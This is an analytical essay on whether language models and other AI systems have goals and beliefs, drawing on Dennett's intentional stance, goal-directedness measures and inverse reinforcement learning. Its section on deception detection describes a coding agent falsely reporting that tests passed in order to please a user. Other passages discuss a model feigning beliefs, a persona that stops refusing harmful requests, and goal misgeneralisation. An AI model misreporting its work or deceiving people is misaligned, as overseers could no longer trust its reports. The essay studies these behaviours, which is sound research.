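One reason for the variety is that an observer has to attribute goals and beliefs together. McGregor and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs to succeed only once in two rounds. It has a 90% chance of succeeding in the first round and never learns whether it did. In the second round, action A will succeed if the agent succeeded in the first, and action B will succeed if it failed. The agent should choose B, because it gains nothing from a second success. An observer who thought the agent wanted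 to succeed in the second round would conclude from this choice that it believed it had failed in the first. Levine makes the general point that behaviour can never reveal both an agent's goal and its beliefs without further assumptions, because many pairs of goals and beliefs lead to the same actions.

The theorem shows that a suitable goal always exists, but this is less of a threat to *Agents and Devices* than it looks, because Orseau and colleagues ask whether the goal is a simpler description than the alternative. The goal that the theorem guarantees is to do exactly what the system does. This goal is as complicated as the behaviour itself, so the penalty on complexity counts heavily against it. McGregor and colleagues don't defend such goals. They say that their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, which is that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems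 than for others. They also say that they can't yet tell which attributions are better, and they suspect that the answer will involve limits on a system's memory and computing power.

The measures therefore depend on the observer in different ways. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge, which the priors represent. A long enough record of behaviour usually outweighs a difference in priors. In MEG, however, no amount of data makes up for a poor choice of variables, because the score concerns only the variables the researcher chose.

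None of this makes the results arbitrary. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) considers systems that keep something within limits, such as a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. It proves that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as its sensors respond, though the beliefs may be trivial. The observer chooses the limits, because the physics of the room doesn't determine what its temperature ought to be, and another observer might choose other limits and attribute other beliefs. But whether the system stays within given limits is a physical fact that anyone can check. The paper cites *Real Patterns* for the view that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

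Two researchers who agree on the variables, the environment and the class of utility functions will calculate the same MEG score for the same policy. Experiments can also narrow these choices. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, an observer who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour. The observer must see everything relevant, and the agent must maximise its utility perfectly in every new environment. No actual system meets those conditions.

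Abel and colleagues say that the choice of frame is arbitrary, but they suggest making it less so by preferring the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. Their argument is philosophical, and they have not yet defined reference frames mathematically. They therefore lack the kind of exact rules that physicists use to convert one observer's measurement of a car's speed into another's. Because of those rules, speed isn't considered subjective even though it also depends on the frame of reference.

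There is no general rule of this kind for goals, but MacDermott and colleagues proved a limited one. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, its score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the distant one, using the best utility function for each. For example, a drone might affect next week's sales only through today's deliveries. An observer who measures only the deliveries will still find evidence of goal-directedness if the drone is really pursuing sales, but will describe it as wanting to deliver parcels.

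## Do language models have goals on this view?

A chatbot acts mainly by writing, and MacDermott and colleagues doubted that scoring how strongly it aims at its own text would be very informative. Most philosophers who apply Dennett's criterion to language models do so less formally, by asking whether beliefs and desires explain a chatbot's behavior better than other accounts do.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan gave an early warning about using words like "thinks" to describe language models. When people say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, everyone understands this as a turn of phrase. It is easier to take such words literally when they describe a language model, which often behaves like a person but is built very differently. Shanahan wanted people to look closely at how these systems work before describing them this way,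 though he didn't rule out that a system based on a language model could deserve the description.

### Names that nobody had used before

One rival account treats a language model as a kind of library. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism and trace it to the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and only passes on what people have written. Its words refer to things in the same way as a photocopied page of a biography, which refers to Shakespeare only because the biographer did. The copy would still refer to Shakespeare if the page had blown into the photocopier by accident.

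Models often write sentences that nobody has written before. This looks like a problem for bibliotechnists, but Lederman and Mahowald think they can explain why such sentences are meaningful. They imagine a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with a random name from its data. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it is meaningful because its words come from human writing and the program reliably preserves the grammar. If a program that picked every word at random printed the same sentence by luck, Lederman and Mahowald think its output would mean no more than sand dunes blown into the shape of a sentence.

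New names are harder to explain. Suppose a user asks a model to draw a figure out of keyboard characters and name it. The model calls it Quonby, and later remarks that Quonby's left arm is too long. Nobody had used that name for that figure, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. The explanation is simple if the model intended to name the figure and believes that its arm is too long. Lederman and Mahowald argue that to cover such cases, bibliotechnists would have to complicate their account so much that there would be little reason to prefer it.

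The argument also needs interpretationism as a premise. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should count new names as evidence that models have beliefs and desires. How much this evidence matters depends on that confidence. Suppose someone thinks interpretationism is 30% likely to be true. They think models are 50% likely to have beliefs and desires if it is true, and 10% likely if it is false. Their overall probability is then 22%. If the new names raise the 50% to 80% and change nothing else, the overall probability rises to 31%.

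In the published version, which is more cautious, Lederman and Mahowald say that interpretationists may hold that models have these attitudes, and so have a simple solution to the problem. They emphasise that this view allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and that they are making no claim about consciousness or intelligence. Naming a figure also requires only a brief intention, and a model could have many such intentions without having a goal that lasts from one request to the next.

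### What does ChatGPT want?

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman consider whether chatbots have lasting goals. They use the interpretationist standard of how well attributing beliefs and desires to a system predicts what it does. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin explain that this standard includes how accurate the predictions are, how much they cover, and how easily people can work them out.

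Goldstein and Lederman conclude that chatbots meet this test. They apply it to an instance, meaning the model running in a particular conversation. An instance tends to want to be helpful, honest and harmless, the values its developers tried to reinforce. It also pursues whatever goals the prompt gives it. An observer who knows this can predict that it will translate a letter when asked, and will probably refuse to write an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords.

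Knowing that developers trained a chatbot to be helpful isn't enough to determine which reply would help a particular user, so citing that training doesn't show that the design stance yields the same predictions as the intentional stance. If the user mentioned ten messages ago that their computer runs Linux, an observer can predict that the chatbot will suggest a Linux command, because it wants to help and believes the user has Linux. The training accounts for the desire, but the observer still has to reason from a belief and a desire to an action.

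In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein reach a less definite conclusion. They argue that nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, so they examine both.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the case for representations is strong. Philosophers have proposed that a representation must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in sensible reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, or result from a process of selection. They argue that language models satisfy all five conditions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to classify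 each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The network had been trained only to predict the next move, so the example also counts against the argument that a system trained to predict text can't represent anything else.

The evidence about action is weaker. A chatbot has the dispositions needed for a goal only if its replies are stable enough to be best explained as promoting one. Goldstein and Levinstein find models' behaviour in games suggestive because it resembles the planning that beliefs and desires normally explain, but they consider the data inconclusive. For an interpretationist, the evidence about action matters most. Dennett required no inner representations, so Othello-GPT's accurate representation of the board would not give it a goal if its moves followed no pattern that we could predict by attributing a goal to it.

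### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

Many philosophers reject interpretationism but still find it useful to say that a chatbot wants to solve a puzzle. The philosopher David Chalmers offered them a way to say so in his 2025 paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. On his account, a system has a quasi-belief or quasi-desire if an appropriate scheme for interpreting behaviour would interpret it as having the corresponding belief or desire.

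Interpretationists give the same conditions for belief and desire, but they offer them as a theory of what belief is, which could be false, whereas Chalmers is only stipulating how he will use a new word. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness can therefore agree that a chatbot quasi-believes that Paris is in France. Chalmers calls his position quasi-interpretivism, and it leaves open whether chatbots have real beliefs and desires, whether they are conscious and whether anyone owes them moral consideration.

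Dennett made a similar concession to sceptics in 1971 but later withdrew it, whereas Chalmers accepts that there is a question about whether the beliefs are real and sets it aside. The two positions give the same predictions about a chatbot, because Chalmers can predict from a quasi-desire whatever Dennett can predict from a desire.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" apply too widely. Chalmers himself calls these states "cheap", because even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cross it. Congdon adds that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users. He thinks ELIZA differs in kind from a modern chatbot, and the terms don't capture that difference.

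The tests for real patterns capture some of the difference between ELIZA and a modern chatbot. ELIZA followed a short script, so anyone with the script could predict its questions exactly, and attributing a desire to it would not improve the prediction. Nobody has a comparably short script for a modern chatbot. This makes the difference a matter of degree, which would probably not satisfy Congdon.

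### One belief, sixteen questions

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) turned the interpretationist criterion into an experiment. Language models were given 500 cases in each of three domains. They had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the transcript of a Werewolf game was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

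For each case, the models answered three questions about how likely the event was and thirteen that asked for a decision. Most of the decision questions came in sets of three that differed only in wording. For example, one prompt was an instruction to act if the probability was above 20%. Another offered a bet that would win four points if the event occurred and lose one if it didn't. In a third, missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm. If the event has probability p, the expected gain from the bet is 4p − (1 − p) points, which is positive when p is above 20%, so all three prompts call for the same decision.

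Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number between 0 and 1, z, represents how strongly the model believes in the event. With a flexible enough formula, one number could encode any set of sixteen answers, which is a version of the triviality objection. To avoid this, they required the chance of acting to rise steadily with z:

logit Pr(act) = α + β·logit(z), with β > 0

Here logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)), and α and β take different values for each question. The model's threshold for acting is the value of z at which logit(z) equals −α/β, where it is equally likely to act or not. The size of β determines how sharply its choices change around the threshold. If two models both have a threshold of 20%, one with a β of 4 acts 90% of the time when z is 0.3 and 4% of the time when z is 0.1. The other, with a β of 1, acts 63% and 31% of the time, so knowing what it believes helps much less in predicting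 what it will do.

Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions remained accurate for a domain, or a way of wording the decision, that they had not used to fit the formula. For the best models, asking for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers.

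Weaker models did much worse. Their probability thresholds for acting also changed with the wording and were often higher when the prompt described the decision as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models. An interpretationist should therefore be more willing to ascribe beliefs to capable models than to weak ones, although a sceptic can accept all the predictions and still deny that z is a belief.

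The results are less informative about goals because the prompts supplied them. When the prompt specified how much worse it was to miss a case than to raise a false alarm, the strongest models acted roughly as someone with those priorities would. This supports Goldstein and Lederman's claim that instances pursue goals stated in the prompt. The results don't show what a model favours when the prompt doesn't specify priorities.

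### Preferences that nobody asked for

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, looked for preferences of that kind. They described pairs of outcomes to a model and asked which it preferred, then tried to explain its choices with a utility function. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers A to B is then:

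Pr(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If A's average utility is one unit higher and both variances are 1, the model should choose A 76% of the time.

This is a demanding test of whether there is a pattern. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, but the formula has only two numbers for each outcome, so it can fit the choices well only if they are largely consistent. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would fit badly. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had fewer such cycles and that a utility function predicted their choices better. The models also had some preferences that no developer would have wanted. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied different values for the lives of people from different countries.

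Other researchers doubt that such preferences belong to the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, studied attempts to measure the cultural values of language models by survey. They found that the results changed a great deal with the question format, and that a model's answers on some cultural dimensions poorly predicted its answers on others. Forcing a model to choose also produces a ranking even if the model would have declined to choose when given the option.

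These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a utility function can fit a model's answers to one questionnaire and fail on another. Mazeika and colleagues found a pattern in choices between written outcomes. To support the claim that GPT-4o has the corresponding goal, the utilities that fit those choices would also have to predict what it does outside questionnaires, such as when it allocates medical supplies.

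In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities toward a goal they have been given. A model may fail at a task because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one it has. To separate these causes, the researchers tested each ability in a smaller task, then estimated how well the model would do on the full task if it used all of them. For example, a model might measure blocks accurately when told to, but take only one careless measurement when asked to build the tallest possible tower. Its result on the tower would be worse than its abilities allow, and the gap would be evidence that it isn't fully directed at the goal.

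Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out plans. Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. How far they fell short was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The consistency is more interesting because it suggests that how fully a model pursues a given goal is a stable pattern, separate from how capable it is.

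### Which thing has the goals?

Another of Congdon's objections to quasi-desires is that a model's apparent beliefs and desires can reverse at once if someone tells it to act as a villain. He thinks anything a single prompt can reverse is better described as a prediction about text that depends heavily on context than as a state of mind.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured such a reversal inside a network. Using a model's internal activity while it acted as the usual helpful assistant, the experimenters trained a probe to estimate how much the model preferred a task. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the probe's scores were on average 4.52 points lower for harmful tasks than for benign ones. When a prompt told the model to be evil, they were 1.15 points higher for harmful tasks. A second probe, applied to a different network's representation of the same conversations,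 gave benign tasks higher scores under both the assistant (by 3.23 points) and the evil prompt (by 1.01). The first probe was therefore probably tracking what the current character preferred, not just which tasks were harmful.

Whether this counts against ascribing goals depends on what is supposed to have them. One candidate is a persona, which Beckmann and Butlin use to mean a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits that a model can adopt repeatedly, such as the helpful assistant. The table lists the main candidates and how well a single set of goals would predict the behaviour of each.

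| Candidate | How well would one set of goals predict it? |
|---|---|
| The trained network, across all its conversations | Poorly, because prompts give it different characters |
| A piece of hardware running the network | Poorly, because it may process parts of many conversations at once |
| An instance, which is the network at work in one conversation | Fairly well, unless its character changes partway through |
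| A thread, which is a whole conversation even if the network changes | Fairly well, with an extra risk each time the network changes |
| A persona within one conversation | Well, for as long as that persona lasts |
| A persona across conversations | Well for the helpful assistant, less certainly for others |

Chalmers favours the thread. A company may process one reply in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, and may switch to a different network partway through. The user still seems to be talking to the same thing, because each stage receives the whole conversation so far.

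Beckmann and Butlin argue that a change of network disrupts more than this suggests. In an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, the chatbot Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and a representation of "rabbit" was active before it wrote the first word. If another network had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received the words but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". An interpretationist can accept this and still say that some goals survive the change, such as the desire to find a rhyme, which would predict the line whichever network finished it. The intention to end with "rabbit" would predict the line only if the original network finished it.

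Which persona speaks next also depends on something that isn't in the written conversation. Beckmann and Butlin started with a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had gradually begun to speak as a conscious being. A model stores the results of its earlier processing and uses them in later replies. They shifted the stored results for the model's own earlier replies towards the helpful assistant, without changing a word of the conversation. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original stored results, and a "language model" every time with the altered ones. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it means that an observer who has read the whole conversation may still predict the wrong persona.

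On this view, not every character a model plays is a persona. Its proponents cite work in which an assistant playing Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, still refused harmful requests, while a model in which the character was more deeply induced did not refuse them. In the first case, the assistant's desire to avoid harm still predicts what it will do, and Voldemort's desires predict only how it will talk.

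Smolin and Wilder measured how much beliefs vary between instances of the same network. They took 30 cases in each domain and had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case. After each piece, they asked several times how likely the event was. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers from one instance usually helped predict the decisions of another that had reasoned differently about the same case, but an instance's own answers generally predicted them better. If the test is where beliefs predict best, they belong partly to the network and partly to the instance.

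More than one description can meet Dennett's criterion, as in the case of Jones and Brown. "Claude tends to be honest" might be the best prediction across thousands of conversations, while "it wants to beat me at chess" is the best prediction for one of them. *tools agents and sycophantic things*, a LessWrong essay about applying the intentional stance to language models, first assumes that the stance applies to a single chat, then considers the predictor, the simulator and the thread as alternatives. Someone who asks what a model wants has to say which of these they mean before the question has an answer.

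This also gives an interpretationist a reply to Congdon. A system can change its goals and still count as an agent, as Orseau and colleagues' triangle does, but each change an observer allows for makes the description longer. If an observer needed a new and unrelated goal for every prompt, ascribing goals would soon stop making prediction easier. If "it does what the prompt asks unless that would cause harm" predicts most of the changes, the description stays short. Chalmers similarly argues that a core of consistent behaviour is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, even if a model is too inconsistent on some subjects to have any about them. Unstable preferences therefore count more against ascribing particular goals, or one set of goals to a whole network, than against ascribing goals at all.

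### Chimpanzees and deceivers

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers studying whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals are repeating a mistake from the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers tried to teach apes language. One of the best-known apes, a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, seemed to combine signs into sentences. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of Nim, he found that the chimpanzee was largely copying signs his teachers had just made.

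Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in the AI studies. Researchers are too ready to see human traits in models, rely on striking anecdotes, and often lack a clear theory of what they are looking for. For example, an experimenter might tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs, then report it as a discovery when the model does so.

An interpretationist can agree with most of this, because Dennett's criterion calls for reliable predictions over a wide range of cases, and an anecdote provides only one. Nim shows how the test should work. Once someone had enough data to compare the two descriptions, the simpler one, "he copies his teacher", turned out to predict his signs better than "he wants to tell us something". Summerfield and colleagues' criticism applies to researchers who ascribe a goal without making that comparison.

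In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that the criterion itself ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. Interpretationists may not regard this as a fault. Lederman and Mahowald accept that very simple creatures could have beliefs, and Dennett thought that a person differs from a thermostat only in degree. Someone who already believes that desires require feelings or senses will see such broad ascriptions as a reason to reject interpretationism. Success at predicting chatbots' behavior can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept the predictions.

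The fact that a chatbot is only a machine calculating which word comes next does not show that it lacks goals, because people have goals and are also made of mindless parts. List quotes Dennett's observation that a human being is made of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each of them a mindless mechanism.

Attempts to detect lies raise a more practical difficulty. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda point out that researchers can't test a lie detector without examples they know are lies. To deceive someone, a model has to say something it believes is false in order to mislead them. Researchers have to infer both the belief and the goal, and each inference depends on the other. If a coding agent wrongly reports that a program passes all its tests, the report is equally consistent with an agent that wants to be honest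 and believes the tests passed, and with one that knows they failed and wants to please the user.

Interpretationists have accepted this circularity since Dennett's example of the mouse, and they usually respond by looking at more kinds of behaviour. If the agent opened the test results before it wrote the report, it probably knew that the tests had failed. If it reports failures accurately to other programs but not to people, a wish to please explains its behaviour better than a mistake does.

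Smolin and Wilder's method is a systematic version of this answer. They fix the goal by stating it in the prompt, vary the stakes and infer the belief from the model's decisions. The strongest models changed their decisions much as the stated stakes required, which is evidence that they were pursuing the stated goal. But a model with the goal of keeping a certain player alive in a game of Werewolf could give sixteen consistent answers by responding each time as if it thought that player was innocent. The experimenters would then recover a single, highly predictive value of z, which would be the belief the model was pretending to have.

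## Can two goal ascriptions fit the same behaviour and disagree about the case that matters?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagined two observers, again called Brown and Jones, who each interpret the behaviour of a woman named Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, and both reliably predict what she does over the long run. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

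Suppose Brown and Jones have each made 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about Ella. They were both right 850 times and both wrong 50 times. They disagreed in the other 100 cases and each was right in 50, so each has been right 900 times. Each attributes the errors to noise. If the 50 cases that only Brown got right had something in common, such as a connection with Ella's family, Jones could improve his interpretation by copying Brown's on that subject. Dennett supposed that there is no such pattern in either set of 50, so neither observer can learn anything from the other's successes.

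If Ella does kill herself, Brown's prediction was correct, but Dennett denied that this must make Brown's interpretation better than Jones's. Jones can call his own failed prediction noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order steak or lobster. The evidence would favour Brown in the last moments before her death, and an observer who looked closely enough might have predicted it much earlier. But Dennett thought this observer would have switched from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance. He concluded that one person's behaviour can contain two different, equally real patterns, with no deeper fact that makes one of them a description of her real beliefs. The observer then chooses between them on practical grounds.

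Dennett still thought that observers could refute an interpretation. Someone might insist that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates and so didn't believe the gun was loaded, and then explain that fantasy by something else. An interpretation that needs more and more excuses like this has failed.

Dennett is right that one failure in a thousand predictions refutes very little. But a track record counts every prediction equally, and anyone who cared about Ella would give more weight to a prediction about suicide than to one about dinner. Someone who knew both interpretations could also do better than someone who picked one. In the example, Brown and Jones are right 94% of the time when they agree, but each is right only half the time when they disagree. A friend who heard that they disagreed about suicide should treat it as an open question and go to see her.

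### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Davidson's comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit makes such rivalry look harmless. If one thermometer reads 10 in Celsius and another reads 50 in Fahrenheit, they don't disagree, because both readings give the same temperature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives a similar example from Davidson. One interpreter takes a speaker's word "Rome" to refer to Rome, and the phrase "is a city in Italy" to apply to Italian cities. Another takes "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and the phrase to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. On both interpretations, "Rome is a city in Italy" is true in exactly the same circumstances. Differences between utility functions that differ only in scale are harmless in the same way.

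Davidson accepted that two interpretations can differ over what a speaker means and believes. Suppose someone calls emeralds blue. An interpreter can say that she means green by "blue" and has a true belief about emeralds, or that she means blue and has a false one. Davidson thought that no fact about the world settles which is right, and that an interpreter may choose either and stick to it. He still held that the two interpretations describe the same facts in different ways.

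Dennett rejected Davidson's comparison with thermometers because Brown and Jones sometimes make different bets. If one bets that she will do something and the other bets that she won't, no conversion rule makes the bets equivalent, and one of them will lose money. The comparison suits interpretations that agree in every prediction, but Brown's and Jones's are only equally good overall. In a footnote, Dennett mentioned a case closer to Davidson's. Two people agree exactly about what a machine will do, but each interprets it as a different Turing machine, so they disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett thought there was no answer to which Turing machine it really is.

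### The mouse that always goes right

Two very simple goals can fit the same behaviour equally well, as Brown's and Jones's interpretations do. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate MEG, their measure of goal-directedness, with a mouse. If the experimenter always puts the cheese on the right and the mouse always goes right, "it wants the cheese" and "it wants to go right" both predict every move and get the highest possible score, ln 2 or 0.69 nats. No other measure of fit could distinguish them, because they make the same prediction on every trial. Their predictions would differ if the experimenter put the cheese on the left.

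One might expect a few exceptions to be enough to tell the goals apart. Suppose the experimenter puts the cheese on the right in 99% of trials, and the mouse goes right every time. The mouse then goes towards the cheese 99% of the time, so the score for wanting the cheese is:

ln 2 + 0.99·ln 0.99 + 0.01·ln 0.01 = 0.64

The drop from 0.69 to 0.64 reflects a consistent error, although it looks like the effect of an occasional slip. Whenever the cheese is on the left, ascribing this goal leads us to predict with 99% confidence that the mouse will go left, and the prediction is wrong every time. The table gives the results for other proportions.

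| Trials with the cheese on the right | Score for "wants the cheese" | Score for "wants to go right" | Chance that "wants the cheese" gives to the mouse's actual move when the cheese is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.693 | No such trials |
| 99.9% | 0.685 | 0.693 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 0.637 | 0.693 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.693 | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 50% |

The score is an average over trials, so a rare situation has little effect on it, even if a lot depends on that situation. The observer may also never see the rare case. If the cheese is on the left in 1% of trials, someone who watches 50 trials has a 61% chance of seeing none of these, and would need to watch about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Scoring those trials separately would reveal the difference, but the observer would need to have seen some and suspect that they matter.

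### Many rewards for one policy

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer a reward function from behaviour, have long known about this problem. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and pointed out that this set is large. A reward function belongs to it if, in every situation, the policy's action leads to at least as much expected reward as any other action would.

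To see why, let r be the value the mouse places on going right and c the value it places on the cheese. When the cheese is on the right, going right is worth r + c and going left is worth 0, so going right is best whenever r + c > 0. When the cheese is on the left, going right is worth r and going left is worth c.

| Value of going right, r | Value of the cheese, c | Best move, cheese on the right | Best move, cheese on the left |
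|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Right | Right |
| 0 | 1 | Right | Left |
| 3 | −2 | Right | Right |
| −2 | 3 | Right | Left |
| 1 | 1 | Right | Either |

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. If r and c can't exceed 1, the widest margin comes from setting both to 1, which describes a mouse that likes the cheese and the right-hand side equally. This is a fair summary of the evidence, but it doesn't help predict which way the mouse will go when the cheese is on the left, because both directions are worth the same.

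Ng and Russell also considered an observer who has only some records of what the system did. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they built the reward for this case from a limited set of features of each situation. If the observer's list includes the cheese but leaves out direction, wanting the cheese is the only goal that fits the mouse's behaviour, because the choice of features has already ruled out the goal of moving in a particular direction.

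More varied evidence helps to distinguish between goals that fit the same behaviour. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that if an agent's choices follow a soft-optimal rule like the one in MEG, an observer can recover its reward, up to a constant, by watching it pursue that reward in sufficiently different environments. The observer can also sometimes do this by watching the agent with two different discount factors, which determine how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. But their result assumes that the observer knows how the agent's choices depend on its reward.

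### A goal and its mirror image

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is the agent's reward function and p is its planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skills and biases. A pair is a possible explanation of a policy π if p(R) = π.

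They assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, π, and so can predict what the agent would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function could be the agent's, because for any reward function one can choose a planner that ignores it and always produces π. The table applies some of their pairs of planner and reward function to a mouse that goes to the cheese wherever it is.

| Reward | Planner | Resulting description of the mouse |
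|---|---|---|
| Cheese is good | Does what serves the reward best | It wants cheese and gets it |
| Cheese is bad | Does what serves the reward worst | It hates cheese and always blunders into it |
| Nothing matters | Ignores the reward | It has a fixed habit |
| One point for each move it actually makes | Takes the best immediate action | It wants to do exactly what it does |

The usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they show that this doesn't help. Let −R be the reward function with every value reversed, and let −p be the planner that reverses whatever reward it receives and then does what p would do. The two reversals cancel out:

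−p(−R) = p(R) = π

A program that produces (p, R) therefore needs only a short addition to produce (−p, −R). The addition is the same length however complicated the agent is, so we can't use simplicity to tell a rational agent with a goal from an anti-rational agent with the opposite goal.

The fixed habit is even harder to exclude. Every pair that explains the policy contains enough information to reconstruct it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, and describing the mouse as having a fixed habit is only slightly more complicated than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any description people would find reasonable is more complicated. Such a description of a human being would have to specify how much each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay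 for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational and may change their minds when someone argues with them. Armstrong and Mindermann offer examples like these as support for the conjecture and don't claim to have proved it. All of their results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which any chosen pair has a very short description.

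They point out that people still judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone.

Dennett's procedure makes an assumption of this kind because it starts by treating the system as rational. This rules out the explanation that the mouse hates cheese and always blunders into it. MEG rules out that explanation only in the version that gives negative scores to policies that do worse than chance, and that version also in effect assumes that agents generally get what they want.

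The assumption works less well for ordinary, partial irrationality. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that discusses Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, compares general relativity with the theory that tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. Both theories make the same predictions, so a physicist can use either. Two sets of preferences can also make the same predictions about a person, but an AI built to satisfy one might act very differently from one built to satisfy the other.

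A commenter on the post gave the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. They may want coffee, or they may prefer not to drink it but be unable to wake up without it. A helpful AI would bring more coffee in the first case and help them cut down in the second. A less careful AI might use the same reasoning to conclude that people want heroin, since they would act as if they wanted it after trying it, and that they avoid it now only by mistake.

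(p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so the choice between them doesn't matter if the aim is only to predict a system. It does matter if someone changes the planner. If engineers could make the mouse perfectly rational without affecting its goal, it would keep going to the cheese if it wanted cheese, but start avoiding it if it hated cheese. A developer who hopes to make an AI system better at pursuing its goals therefore has a reason to care which account of its current mistakes is right, even if both predict its present behaviour perfectly.

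### The coin at the end of the level

Wanting cheese and wanting to go right predict different behaviour, unlike a goal and its mirror image. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately set up a similar case. They trained a system whose behaviour fit two goals equally well, then tested it where the two goals predicted different behaviour. Jack Koch, the second author, also wrote *Grokking the Intentional Stance*.

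The agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. It got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The game generates its levels automatically, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them. But in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

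Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Getting stuck or running into a monster would instead be a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices to make this distinction precise. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but an agent description still fits its behaviour better than a device description.

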